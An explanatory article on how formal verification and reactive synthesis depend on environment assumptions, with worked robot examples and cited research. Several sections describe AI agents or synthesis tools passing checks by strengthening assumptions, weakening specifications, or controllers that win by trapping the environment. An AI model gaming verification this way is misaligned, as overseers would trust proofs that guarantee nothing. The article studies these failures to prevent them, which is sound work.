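# Can an AI System Pass Formal Verification by Weakening the Environment Model It Writes?

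## How a formal proof depends on assumptions about the environment

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system behaves as intended. Testing can reveal faults on the inputs tried, whereas a proof covers every possible run. Engineers use formal verification for cryptographic libraries, processors, robot controllers and other systems whose failure would be serious. However, the proof is about a mathematical description, part of which covers the system's environment, meaning the other programs, users, networks and physical world outside it. Even with a flawless proof, the system can fail if the environment does something that the description left out.

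A verifier is a program that checks whether a system satisfies a required property, called the guarantee, G. It takes as input a description of the system, the guarantee, and an environment model, which formally describes what the environment may do. The environment model serves as an assumption, A, that restricts the environment's behaviour, and the verifier tries to prove "if A then G". Proofs about systems of any size have this form. For a single function, A is the precondition, which states what the code may assume about its inputs, and G is the postcondition, which states what must hold when the function returns.

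The conditional "if A, then G" is false only when A holds and G fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) tabulates the four possible cases and notes that when A fails, the system may do anything. One of its examples is a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 101 planes arrive, the system can stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification.

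The verifier also cannot check whether A is true. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) write in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that verification finds the bugs in a model or shows that there are none, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

### A robot with one metre to stop

Suppose a robot is driving at 2 m/s when its sensors detect an obstacle 1 m ahead, and the property to be proved is that it stops within that distance. With constant deceleration a, a robot moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the environment model assumes that the brakes and floor together provide at least 4 m/s² of deceleration, the worst-case stopping distance is 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m, and verification succeeds. But if the real floor is smooth and allows only 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m and hits the obstacle.

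Every step of that proof is correct. It needs braking of about 2 m/s², which we get by setting v²/(2a) equal to 1 m and ignoring the borderline case where the robot stops just touching the obstacle.

| Assumed braking | Worst stopping distance | Does the check pass? | True of the 1.5 m/s² floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 4 m/s² | 0.5 m | yes | no |
| at least 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | yes, barely | no |
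| at least 1.5 m/s² | 1.33 m | no | yes |
| more than 0 | no upper limit | no | yes |

The check fails under both assumptions that are true of this floor, which is useful because it reveals that the robot is too fast. With braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot can stop within 1 m only from about 1.73 m/s or less, so its designer should slow it down. The verifier would also report success if the assumed braking were raised from 1.5 to 4 m/s², but that would not change the robot.

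A false assumption does not always lead to a collision. On a floor that allows braking at 3 m/s², the assumption of 4 m/s² is also false, but the robot still stops in 0.67 m. It stops in time because the floor provides enough grip, not because of the proof, which does not apply here.

Published proofs of this kind are more careful. Mitsch and colleagues worked in a theorem prover called KeYmaera and kept the minimum braking as a symbol, b, so that their theorem holds for every positive value. Before the controller may accelerate, the distance to the obstacle must exceed

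v²/(2b) + (c/b + 1)(cε²/2 + εv)

where c is the robot's greatest acceleration and ε the longest delay before the controller can react. For a robot that merely holds its speed (c = 0) and reacts within 0.1 s, the added term comes to 0.2 m, and the braking needed in the example rises from 2 to 2.5 m/s². A theorem that leaves b open cannot be wrong about the floor. The risk moves to whoever fills in the number.

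### Stronger assumptions, weaker environments

The vocabulary can be confusing because a "weaker environment" means a "stronger assumption". An assumption is stronger when it rules out more environment behaviours. "At least 4 m/s²" is stronger than "at least 2 m/s²", since any floor that delivers 4 also delivers 2. Removing behaviours from the environment model strengthens the assumption and makes the environment a weaker opponent, so the guarantee becomes easier to prove. In the extreme case, no environment can satisfy the assumption, and every guarantee can be proved. This is one kind of vacuous pass, a successful check that never tests the guarantee.

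An assumption is too strong if it rules out something the real environment does, and too weak if it permits behaviour under which the system cannot meet the guarantee, as "more than 0" does in the table. The weakest sufficient assumption permits as much environment behaviour as possible while the system can still meet the guarantee. A stronger assumption can still be true of the real environment. For example, "at least 4 m/s²" is true of a rubber floor that allows 5, and the only drawback is that the proof does not cover floors that allow less than 4.

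Weakening an assumption often means proving a weaker guarantee. Mitsch and colleagues first assume that obstacles never move, and prove that the robot never collides. Then they let obstacles move in any way below a known top speed. No controller can prevent every collision under this assumption, because an obstacle may run into a parked robot, so they prove only that the robot does not collide while it is moving. The looser model is an over-approximation, which means it permits everything the real environment can do and possibly more. Permitting too much is safe because a guarantee that holds for every permitted behaviour also holds for the real ones.

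### The assume-guarantee rule

If the environment is itself a program, one can try to prove the assumption about it too. This is the idea behind assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Its main attraction is that checking each part separately may be possible even when checking the whole system is not. The number of states in a combined system is the product of the numbers of states in its parts, so checking the whole quickly becomes impossible.

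Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, give the simplest form of the rule. It concerns two components, M1 and M2, that run together:

- Premise 1: M1 satisfies G whenever its environment satisfies A.
- Premise 2: M2 satisfies A, with no assumption of its own.
- Conclusion: M1 and M2 together satisfy G.

Engineers call proving premise 2 "discharging" the assumption. When A is a safety property (defined below), this means checking that A includes every sequence of actions M2 can produce, that is, that A over-approximates M2.

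*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) contains a short proof by contradiction that the rule is sound. Suppose both premises hold but M1 and M2 together can produce a run that violates G. The actions in that run in which M2 takes part form a sequence that M2 can produce, so by premise 2 the sequence lies within A. M1 can therefore produce the same run in an environment that satisfies A, which contradicts premise 1. Without premise 2, there is no guarantee that M2's behaviour lies within A, and the proof fails.

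The robot example shows that neither premise alone prevents a collision. If we assume at least 4 m/s², premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails, and the robot collides. If we assume at least 1.5 m/s², premise 2 holds but premise 1 fails, and the robot still collides.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu also give a precise definition of the weakest assumption for M1, here written A*. An environment satisfies A* exactly when M1 meets G in that environment. For any component with finitely many states, such an assumption exists and an algorithm can construct it. A usable assumption thus has to fit between two limits:

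behaviours of M2 ⊆ A ⊆ A*

The left-hand inclusion is premise 2 and the right-hand one is premise 1. If the whole system is safe, at least one assumption satisfies both inclusions, because M2 itself can be used as the assumption. If the whole system is unsafe, no assumption satisfies both, so a proof can pass only if one of them is violated. A verifier that receives only M1, A and G checks only the right-hand inclusion.

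When M2 is software, a tool can check the left-hand side as well. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to help write environment models for parts of embedded C programs. Its introductory example is a loop that fills an array of ten entries but runs one step too far, so a record count of 10 causes a write past the end of the array. The count comes from a function outside the part under verification, which is replaced by a stand-in. The verifier finds the error if the stand-in assumes `count <= 10`, but misses it if the stand-in assumes `count < 10`. AutoSOUP starts with permissive stand-ins, infers assumptions that would remove the reported violations, and then checks those assumptions against the program that surrounds the component. If the surrounding program breaks an assumption, that points to a real error.

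Nothing comparable exists when M2 is a floor, a crowd or a user. An engineer can measure the floor in a hundred places or record what users type for a year, but this gives only empirical evidence about A, and premise 2 covers every behaviour, including those nobody has yet observed. Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism towards assumptions about components that interact physically with the world and about the work of human operators. Most of M2 is of this sort for an AI agent that acts on the open internet or moves about a building.

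### Synthesis as a game

In all of these examples, the system existed before the check. In reactive synthesis, a program instead constructs the system from its specification, so the result is correct by construction. "Reactive" means that the system runs indefinitely and responds to inputs as they come. The approach goes back to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. The search accepts any system that satisfies "if A then G", even one that the person who wrote the formula did not intend.

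Researchers treat the task as a game between two players, the system and the environment. *SemML* (2025), a paper on a synthesis tool, describes a game in which the environment chooses the inputs at each step, the system then chooses the outputs, and this continues forever. The system wins if the infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. Because the specification must hold for all inputs, the system needs a strategy, a rule for choosing outputs, that wins against every input sequence the environment could produce. If such a strategy exists, the specification is realizable, and the strategy is the finished program. If none exists, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of choosing inputs that defeats every possible system.

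The specifications use temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every step from now on, "eventually p" means that it holds now or at some later step, and "next p" means that it holds one step from now. (The literature abbreviates these operators to G, F and X. This G is different from the G that stands for guarantee.) *SemML* gives the example of a system that must grant a request at the following step, and only then: always (request ↔ next grant). This is realizable because the system only has to remember whether a request came in at the previous step.

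Reversing the formula makes it impossible to implement. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) specifies a grant exactly when a request will arrive one step later. Many sequences satisfy this specification, so it is consistent, but a system would need to know requests in advance to satisfy it reliably. The environment can defeat any system by looking at its output and then sending a request only if there was no grant. Pnueli contrasts this with an inconsistent specification, such as "grant and not grant", which no sequence satisfies.

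The two basic kinds of temporal property are safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a grant after every request. A finite recording can prove that a safety property has failed but, as Bloem and colleagues point out, it cannot prove that a liveness property has failed, because the good event may still happen later. An observer can therefore detect when the environment violates a safety assumption, but not when it violates a pure liveness assumption.

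Synthesis from arbitrary temporal formulas takes a great deal of computation, so much practical work uses a restricted form called GR(1). *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, gives an algorithm for GR(1) synthesis whose effort grows only with the square of the number of system states. The main part of a GR(1) specification is again a conditional. If the environment makes each of several conditions true infinitely often ("always eventually"), the system must make each of its own conditions true infinitely often.

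In synthesis, assumptions that are too weak make a specification unrealizable. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, encountered several such specifications while specifying hardware, and simplified one to an example with three signals. The environment controls "request" and "cancel", and the system controls "grant". The system must answer every request with a grant at the next step or later, but "grant" must stay low for one step after any cancel or grant. If the environment sends "cancel" at every step, no system can meet both requirements once a request arrives.

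The remedy is to add one of many possible assumptions about "cancel". Both "always not cancel" and "always eventually not cancel" make the specification realizable, so a synthesis program succeeds with either. The first rules out far more environment behavior, and a system synthesized under it would ignore the cancel signal. Chatterjee and colleagues want an assumption that is "as weak as possible" and constrains only the environment, and they show that a unique weakest one does not always exist. The second condition matters because some assumptions refer to the system's own outputs, and the system may then be able to force the environment to break them. A specification is well-separated if the system cannot do this.

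### Who writes the assumption

Traditionally a person wrote the specification, usually one who wanted to find the system's faults. AI models now write specifications too, along with the code and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of seven AI agents in which one writes the specification, another writes the implementation, and a third repairs the proof until the verifier accepts it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that coding agents both wrote and verified. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), agents produce every theory, proof and line of code, and the human reviews only the specifications. Philipp lists as a threat an agent that weakens a specification until it is trivial, and his design must hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing. One way to weaken a specification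 is to strengthen the assumption A, because "if A then G" requires less of the system as A rules out more.

An AI system can also write a bad environment model without any such incentive. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in verifying the plans of AI agents. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into a formal planning language, which describes what actions are possible and what they do. Between 24.8% and 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

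Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, built a benchmark in which the model has to work from its own specification throughout. They warn that a specification which excludes valid inputs "may make verification artificially easy". In their scoring, a postcondition earns credit if it implies the reference postcondition, so it may be stronger than the reference. A precondition earns credit only if the reference precondition implies it, so a model that narrows the permitted inputs earns nothing. This comparison depends on a reference precondition that people prepared in advance, which an agent working in an unfamiliar environment will seldom have.

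## Four ways an assumption can make an unsafe system pass

If a verifier accepts whatever environment model it receives, a system that writes its own model can always pass, however unsafe the system is. This is because a strategy that wins under one assumption also wins under any stronger one, a property that *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) calls anti-monotonicity.

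The proof is short. A system's strategy wins under an assumption A if it meets the guarantee against every environment strategy that satisfies A. Let A′ be stronger than A. Every environment strategy that satisfies A′ also satisfies A, so a system that wins under A wins against it too. The plain conditional behaves in the same way: if A′ implies A, and A implies G, then A′ implies G. (This concerns what is true. A real tool could still run out of time on a stronger assumption if the formula is more complicated.)

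A search could choose the system and the assumption together, scoring each pair 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. This score doesn't depend on whether the assumption is true, and strengthening the assumption never lowers the score. Under the strongest assumption, "false", which no environment satisfies, every system scores 1.

When a check fails, some stronger assumption will always make it pass, while repairing the system may be difficult, or impossible if the specification is unrealizable. Once the check passes, weakening the assumption can make it fail again, but strengthening it further cannot. A process that makes random edits and keeps those that pass will therefore tend to accumulate restrictions on the environment, even without any intent to deceive or any understanding of what the assumption means.

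Few reviewers would accept the formula "false" as an environment model, but less obvious assumptions can also make an unsafe system pass. The assumptions may contradict each other, the system may be able to make them fail, they may not hold in the real environment, or the model may leave out whatever causes the harm.

### Contradictory assumptions

Suppose the robot's environment model includes the assumption that the floor allows braking of at least 4 m/s². Someone later adds an assumption for wet floors that braking is at most 3 m/s². Each assumption is plausible, but no floor satisfies both, so together they are equivalent to "false". A verifier can then prove that the robot stops within 1 m at any speed, and also that it never stops.

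Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues exclude this case by definition in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018). They treat an assumption as a set of strategies the environment might follow, and require the set to contain at least one strategy, because otherwise there would be no run to test.

### Assumptions that the system can break

Even a consistent assumption is useless if the system can make it false. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a coach who promises to win a match if no player on the team gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

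In their formal example, an environment sends requests and a system grants them. The environment model assumes that requests arrive infinitely often and that after each request the environment waits for a grant before sending another. The guarantee is that the system grants every request at the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment has to break one of the assumptions, because it either sends a second request without waiting for a grant or sends at most one request in the whole run. The specification only requires the guarantee to hold if the assumptions do, so a system that does nothing satisfies it in every run.

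Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, describe such solutions as valid but usually undesired. Bloem and colleagues point out that a synthesis program may produce one merely because it favors small circuits, and a circuit that ignores requests can be very small.

### What the specification alone reveals

A single test detects both contradictory assumptions and ones the system can break. It swaps the roles of the two players and checks whether the environment has a strategy that satisfies the assumptions whatever the system does. No such strategy exists if the assumptions contradict each other or if the system can break them. The test requires only the formula and a list of which signals each side controls, so one can run it without knowing anything about the world.

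Aminof and colleagues show that for general temporal-logic formulas this test is as hard as synthesis itself, with a worst-case running time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The test is also strict. The request assumptions above fail it even though they reasonably describe a well-behaved client, and Bloem and colleagues call the condition "rather strong".

An assumption can pass the test and still be harmful, as a two-signal example from Aminof and colleagues shows. In a version adapted to the robot, the environment first decides whether a person steps in front, and the robot then decides whether to move. The goal is that if a person steps in front, the robot stays still. The assumption, oddly, is that if a person steps in front, the robot moves. The environment cannot control the robot, so it can guarantee the assumption only by keeping people away. It is able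 to do that, so the assumption passes the test.

But if people stay away, every controller achieves the goal, including one that always moves. That controller therefore wins against every environment strategy that satisfies the assumption. It does not satisfy the plain conditional, because the assumption holds and the goal fails in a run where a person steps in front and the robot moves. A verifier that checks only environments guaranteed to satisfy the assumption would approve a dangerous controller that a check of individual runs would reject. Aminof and colleagues prove that, for every assumption that passes the role-swapping test, the two definitions agree on whether a suitable system exists, so synthesis programs can work with the plain conditional.

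### False assumptions

The braking robot passed because of an assumption that was consistent and outside its control, but false. The assumption of "at least 4 m/s²" passes the role-swapping test because an environment can satisfy it by providing a rubber floor. The assumption in Chatterjee and colleagues' hardware example that nobody ever sends "cancel" also passes, because an environment can satisfy it by never sending "cancel".

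No analysis of the specification can find this fault. The same robot, with the same environment model and proof, could operate in a warehouse with a rubber floor, where the assumption is true, or in a lobby with smooth tiles, where it is false. The files are identical in both cases, so any program that reads only the files must give the same answer for both.

The formal text only partly determines what an assumption refers to. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, defines a "designation" as an informal description of what a formal term means in the environment. The formula may contain a symbol for braking, but only a designation specifies whether this means braking on a dry floor with new tyres or on any floor the robot might meet. The verifier never uses the designation, so an author can make an assumption true or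 false by changing the designation, without affecting the proof.

### Missing parts of the model

Suppose the robot carries a pot of hot soup, and the environment model describes positions, speeds and braking but not the soup. The verified controller brakes hard and stops well short of the obstacle, but the soup spills and scalds a bystander. The proof is correct, and every stated assumption may be true, but the guarantees do not cover scalding because the model has no variables to describe it.

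Some omissions are unavoidable. Abadi and Lamport observe in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) that no component works as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Their example is a digital circuit that receives a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. They conclude that the environment specification must rule out such inputs. If the model represents each input by a variable that can only be 0 or 1, it rules out the intermediate voltage without any written assumption.

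Omissions are harder to review than false assumptions because there is no line in the model to check. A reviewer who reads "at least 4 m/s²" can measure the floor, but a reviewer of the soup-carrying robot has to know from elsewhere that it carries soup. Leaving out an actor also removes everything that actor might do, so by anti-monotonicity it can only make the remaining guarantees easier to prove.

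### Weakening the guarantee

An author can also get an unsafe system through verification by weakening the guarantee. If the robot on the 1.5 m/s² floor has to stop within 2 m instead of 1 m, it passes under a true assumption, because it stops in 1.33 m. The new guarantee is true, and anyone who compares it with the original requirement can see the change. Fixing the guarantee in advance prevents this, but a system that writes the assumption can still pass by strengthening it, which leaves the words "stops within 1 m" unchanged.

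A verifier treats a stronger assumption much like a weaker guarantee. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) defines a contract as an assumption A paired with a guarantee G. Replacing G with "A fails or G holds" doesn't change which systems or environments satisfy the contract. Strengthening A therefore weakens this combined requirement, just as weakening G does.

One can tell them apart by comparing the new contract with an older, trusted one. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) gives two conditions for a new contract to be at least as demanding as an old one:

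- The old assumption implies the new assumption.
- The old assumption and the new guarantee together imply the old guarantee.

Changing the assumption from 1.5 to 4 m/s² violates the condition on assumptions, and changing the stopping distance from 1 to 2 m violates the condition on guarantees. The paper's algorithm for checking these conditions is sound, but a negative answer means only that it could not establish the relation. The comparison also requires that someone has already written a trusted contract.

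A guarantee can weaken even if no one edits it. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, describes a line in the hardware language SystemVerilog that meant "if a, then eventually b". The 2009 revision of the standard changed the meaning of that syntax, making the property always true. Verification tools typically gave no warning, and the change surprised the engineers.

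### Components that vouch for each other

When the environment is another program, engineers can guard against a false assumption by proving that the other program satisfies it. But this protection can fail if the proof about each program assumes the other's guarantee.

Abadi and Lamport illustrate the problem with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. Each process can guarantee that its own variable is always 0 if the other variable is always 0, and both variables do stay at 0. If "always 0" is changed to "eventually 1", each process still satisfies its conditional guarantee, because it would copy a 1 if one appeared. But neither process ever produces a 1, so neither variable eventually becomes 1.

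The two cases differ because "always 0" is a safety property and "eventually 1" is a liveness property. For "always 0" to fail, one process would have to change its variable first. The other variable would still be 0 at that moment, so the process would have broken its guarantee while its assumption was true, which its own proof rules out. A failure of "eventually 1" has no such moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission that do not occur at any particular instant".

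Circular reasoning becomes sound if each component relies only on what the other has done so far. In *Formal Verification of McMillan’s Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) used a theorem prover to check McMillan's rule, which is of this kind. Each component must satisfy its guarantee at time t if the other's guarantee has held at every earlier time. At time 0 there are no earlier times, so both guarantees must hold. They then hold at time 1, and so on by induction. Rushby mentions a fault-tolerant computer architecture that needs such a rule because synchronizing its clocks in one round depends on which machines belonged to the group in the previous round, and group membership depends on synchronization in the round before that.

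Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that a sound circular rule whose conditions can be checked one component at a time cannot verify every correct system. This holds for the usual classes of temporal properties. A system that fails such a check may therefore still be correct.

Agarwal and colleagues found the unsound version in commercial chip design. A master module and a slave module exchanged data, and each had a two-item queue. The master would not accept the next item until it received the end of an earlier message, but the end of that message was stuck behind that item in the slave's queue, so the modules waited for each other forever. Each module still passed its own check because the check assumed that the other would eventually respond.

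Replacing "eventually" with a fixed deadline exposed the fault. With the master's deadline set at 8 clock cycles, the slave failed its check whenever its deadline was 11 cycles or fewer, and the master failed whenever the slave's deadline was 10 or more, so at least one check failed for every slave deadline. Other values for the master's deadline gave similar results.

Safety properties can also go wrong if the tool mishandles them. In another design from the same engineers, one module sent packets to a second module, whose buffer held eight. The sender was not supposed to overfill the buffer, and the receiver was not supposed to remove a packet when the buffer was empty, but a bug sometimes made it do so. This made a four-bit counter wrap round from 0 to 15, which violated the assumption that the sender never overfills the buffer. Some tools discard any run that cannot continue without violating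 an assumption, so they discarded every run that revealed the bug and reported that the receiver was correct.

In that design, the guarantee failed one step before the assumption did. The plain conditional "if A then G" is still satisfied, because A is false for the run as a whole. Abadi and Lamport recommend a stricter specification, in which the guarantee must stay true for at least one step longer than the assumption. Under this rule, the receiver's bug counts as a failure whatever happens to the counter afterwards.

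## Synthesis programs that win by breaking their own assumptions

A synthesis program searches for a strategy that satisfies the formula "if A then G" and returns one if any exists. The formula is its only criterion. Several research groups have found that the returned strategies often satisfy the formula by making A false, even when a strategy that does the intended job is available.

### What the formula rewards

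In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem and colleagues write the plain conditional as a payoff table and compare it with two alternatives. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| Assumption | Guarantee | Plain "if A then G" | Prefer the guarantee | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fails | holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| holds | fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
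| fails | fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the plain conditional, a run in which everything fails scores as well as one in which everything works. In the cooperative column, the run in which everything fails ranks last. That ranking makes sense when the environment is another part of the same product, because forcing that part to misbehave damages the whole product.

The paper proposes four aims for a synthesized system:

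- Be correct: meet the guarantees if the environment meets the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if some environment behaviour makes success impossible, still try in case that behaviour does not occur.
- Cooperate: allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions.

The plain conditional guarantees only correctness. The flight control system that may stop serving planes when the 101st arrives is lazy. It might be able to handle far more than 100 planes if they do not all signal an emergency at once, and a system that never gives up would try to. Bloem and colleagues compared eleven synthesis approaches and concluded that none achieves all four aims.

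Their request-and-grant example, described earlier, shows how a system can be correct and useless. With r for a request and g for a grant, its formula is:

(always eventually r ∧ always (r → next (¬r W g))) → always (r → next g)

The new operator W is "weak until", so ¬r W g means that r stays false until g becomes true, or forever if g never does. If the system never sets g, this part of the assumption allows no second request, whereas "always eventually r" requires infinitely many. No environment can satisfy both, so the assumption is false and the whole formula is true.

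A system that grants at every step also satisfies the formula, and it serves every request, but the formula does not rank it above the other system. Both are as simple as a circuit can be, since each holds its one output constant.

### A stricter reading of the conditional

GR(1) synthesis closes part of this gap by changing what the conditional means. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem and colleagues divide assumptions and guarantees into initial conditions, safety properties and liveness properties. Under their "strict" reading, the system must keep its safety guarantees as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, even if the environment violates a liveness assumption. Only the system's liveness guarantees depend on the environment's liveness assumptions.

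The system that never grants now loses, because the environment can send one request and then stop. By step 1 the system has broken a safety guarantee, although the environment has broken no safety assumption. Sending no more requests violates only the liveness assumption "always eventually r", and that violation no longer lets the system win after breaking a safety guarantee.

Another example in the same paper has two counters that must increase at every step. The environment's counter cannot go above 10, and the system's cannot go above 5, so both sides eventually fail, the system first. The specification is realizable under the plain conditional, because the environment eventually fails too, but unrealizable under the strict reading, because the system fails first. If the limits are swapped, the environment fails first and the specification is realizable under both readings.

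The strict reading can also expose a specification that the system can satisfy only by making an assumption fail. Suppose the environment controls a switch x and the system controls a switch y. The environment must keep x on and must make the two switches match infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x at every step and must also turn y off infinitely often, which is impossible if x is always on. Under the plain conditional, the system can still win by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its safety guarantee, but the switches never match, so the assumption also fails and the conditional holds. Under the strict reading, the synthesis program reports that the specification is unrealizable, so the specification's author learns that something is wrong with it.

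However, the strict reading does not help if the guarantee is a liveness property. Bloem and colleagues show this by changing one word of the request-and-grant formula, so that the system must grant each request eventually instead of at the next step. A system that never grants a request then breaks no safety guarantee, because a grant could always come later. The environment still cannot meet its assumptions, so the system wins.

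### Two robots in a maze

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) tested what a real synthesis program does when it can win by breaking its own assumptions. They used slugs, which takes GR(1) specifications, and a maze of three columns and two rows that two robots share. Slugs writes the strategy for one robot, and the other robot is the environment.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
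|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | controlled robot's goal | passage | other robot's goal |
| Lower row | other robot's start and goal | passage | controlled robot's start and goal |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column. At each step the other robot moves first, and the controlled robot moves after seeing where it went. Each robot can stay where it is or move one cell into an empty cell. The controlled robot has to visit both of its goals infinitely often.

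If the other robot could behave in any way, it could park in the passage and no strategy would succeed. The specification therefore assumes that the other robot also visits its own two goals infinitely often, which requires it to keep leaving the passage free.

The designers had an obvious strategy in mind. The controlled robot waits in the lower right corner until the other robot has moved to the upper row, then enters the passage. It waits there until the other robot reaches its goal in the upper right, then drives up and across to the upper left. The way back is symmetrical, and both robots reach their goals over and over.

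The strategy from slugs starts the same way if the other robot sets off at once. The controlled robot waits for it to pass through to the upper row, then drives to the lower left corner, which is one of the other robot's goals, and stays there forever. If the other robot does not set off at once, the controlled robot moves into the passage and stays there, which traps the other robot in its corner. In both cases the other robot can no longer visit both its goals, so the assumption is false and the controlled robot never has to reach the upper left.

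Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) note in *Realizability Is Not Enough* that slugs already uses the strict reading. This made no difference here because the parked robot breaks no movement rules. The properties that fail, one on each side, are liveness properties.

Majumdar and colleagues repeated the test on larger mazes, and the ordinary algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. They then made blocking impossible by letting the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over the controlled robot. With this change, the ordinary algorithm produced strategies that carried out the task. The table gives the number of states in each strategy and the computing time. The "non-conflicting" column refers to their repaired algorithm, described below.

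| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary algorithm (blocks) | Non-conflicting algorithm | Ordinary algorithm, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s | 35 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s | 1,119 states, 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s | 3,926 states, 37 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s | 744 states, under 1 s |
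| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s | 4,938 states, 2 s |

In the 3 × 20 maze, the blocking strategy has 64 states and the strategy that shares the passage has 5,799. A search that favours small or quickly found solutions will therefore tend to find the blocking strategy. Majumdar and colleagues built these mazes to show the fault, so the results do not measure how common it is in ordinary specifications. However, they write that tools such as slugs "regularly" produce strategies of this kind.

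### How the algorithm arrives at blocking

The behaviour follows from the way GR(1) synthesis finds winning positions. The algorithm computes sets of positions by repeating a calculation until the set stops changing, and the result is called a fixed point. With one liveness assumption and one liveness guarantee, it nests three such calculations. A position counts as winning if the system can force at least one of the following:

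- the play is at the system's goal and moves on to another winning position;
- the play gets closer to the system's goal;
- the play stays within a set of waiting positions where the environment has not reached its own goal.

The last option has a legitimate use. A robot outside a closed door has to wait for the door to open, and if it never does, the assumption has failed and the robot is not at fault. But a robot that leans against the door to keep it shut is also waiting for it to open. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) point out in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* that the calculation does not distinguish between the two cases.

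They identify a second cause in how the algorithm chooses moves. A position in which the environment has no legal move counts as a win for the system, and the algorithm finds such positions in its first round. When it later turns the sets into a strategy, it gives priority to moves it found early, because these normally lead to the goal fastest. The resulting strategy may therefore trap the environment instead of making progress toward the goal.

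In their example, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15 × 8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which could be a person or another robot. The specification assumes that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two stay next to each other for long. When the obstacle is in the lower left corner, the synthesized robot heads for its goal only if the goal is very close. From many other cells, it drives towards the obstacle and corners it. The obstacle then cannot move away, so the assumption is false and the robot can satisfy the specification without continuing its patrol.

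Ehlers and colleagues reject repairing such a specification by hand, which would mean adding an exception for each way the robot can obstruct the obstacle. They argue that such cases "can be numerous and hard to find" and that finding them would defeat the purpose of synthesis. Requiring the robot to complete its patrol whether or not the assumption holds would not work either, because no strategy could then succeed.

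### Strategies that leave the environment a way out

The alternative is to leave the specification alone and restrict which strategies count as solutions. Majumdar and colleagues call a strategy non-conflicting if the environment can always still meet its liveness assumptions, whatever has happened so far. To state this precisely, let L be the set of infinite runs that can occur under the strategy, and let L_A be those runs in L that satisfy the assumptions. Let pfx stand for the set of all finite beginnings of a set of runs. The condition is:

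pfx(L) = pfx(L_A)

Every finite run that can occur under the strategy must therefore extend to some infinite run in which the assumptions hold. The parked robot fails this test because once it has settled in the lower left corner, the other robot can never visit that corner again. The designers' strategy passes because the other robot can always go on to its next goal.

Non-conflictingness cannot simply be added to the specification as another guarantee, because it depends on which other runs are possible, and a formula used in synthesis is true or false of a single run. For example, a run in which the other robot never reaches its goal may look the same under a non-conflicting strategy and a conflicting one. The strategy is non-conflicting if that robot could have gone to its goal at any time, but not if the controlled robot was in the way.

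Majumdar and colleagues therefore added a fourth fixed point to the algorithm, inside the other three. A waiting position now counts only if some sequence of moves, possibly with the environment's help, leads from it to the system's goal or to a position closer to that goal. The new calculation starts from the goal and works outwards, so it never reaches positions in which the system has blocked all progress. This keeps a path open to the system's goals, though not necessarily to the environment's. Where a run could satisfy every guarantee without satisfying some assumption, they add that assumption to the system's goals, which adds no requirement in runs where the assumptions hold.

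The extra level does not raise the worst-case bound. Evaluating d alternating fixed points over n positions takes a number of steps proportional to n^⌈d/2⌉. The exponent is 2 for both three and four levels, so both algorithms are quadratic. This bound counts operations on whole sets of positions, which is how slugs works. For algorithms that handle positions one at a time, the new method has a worse bound than the old one.

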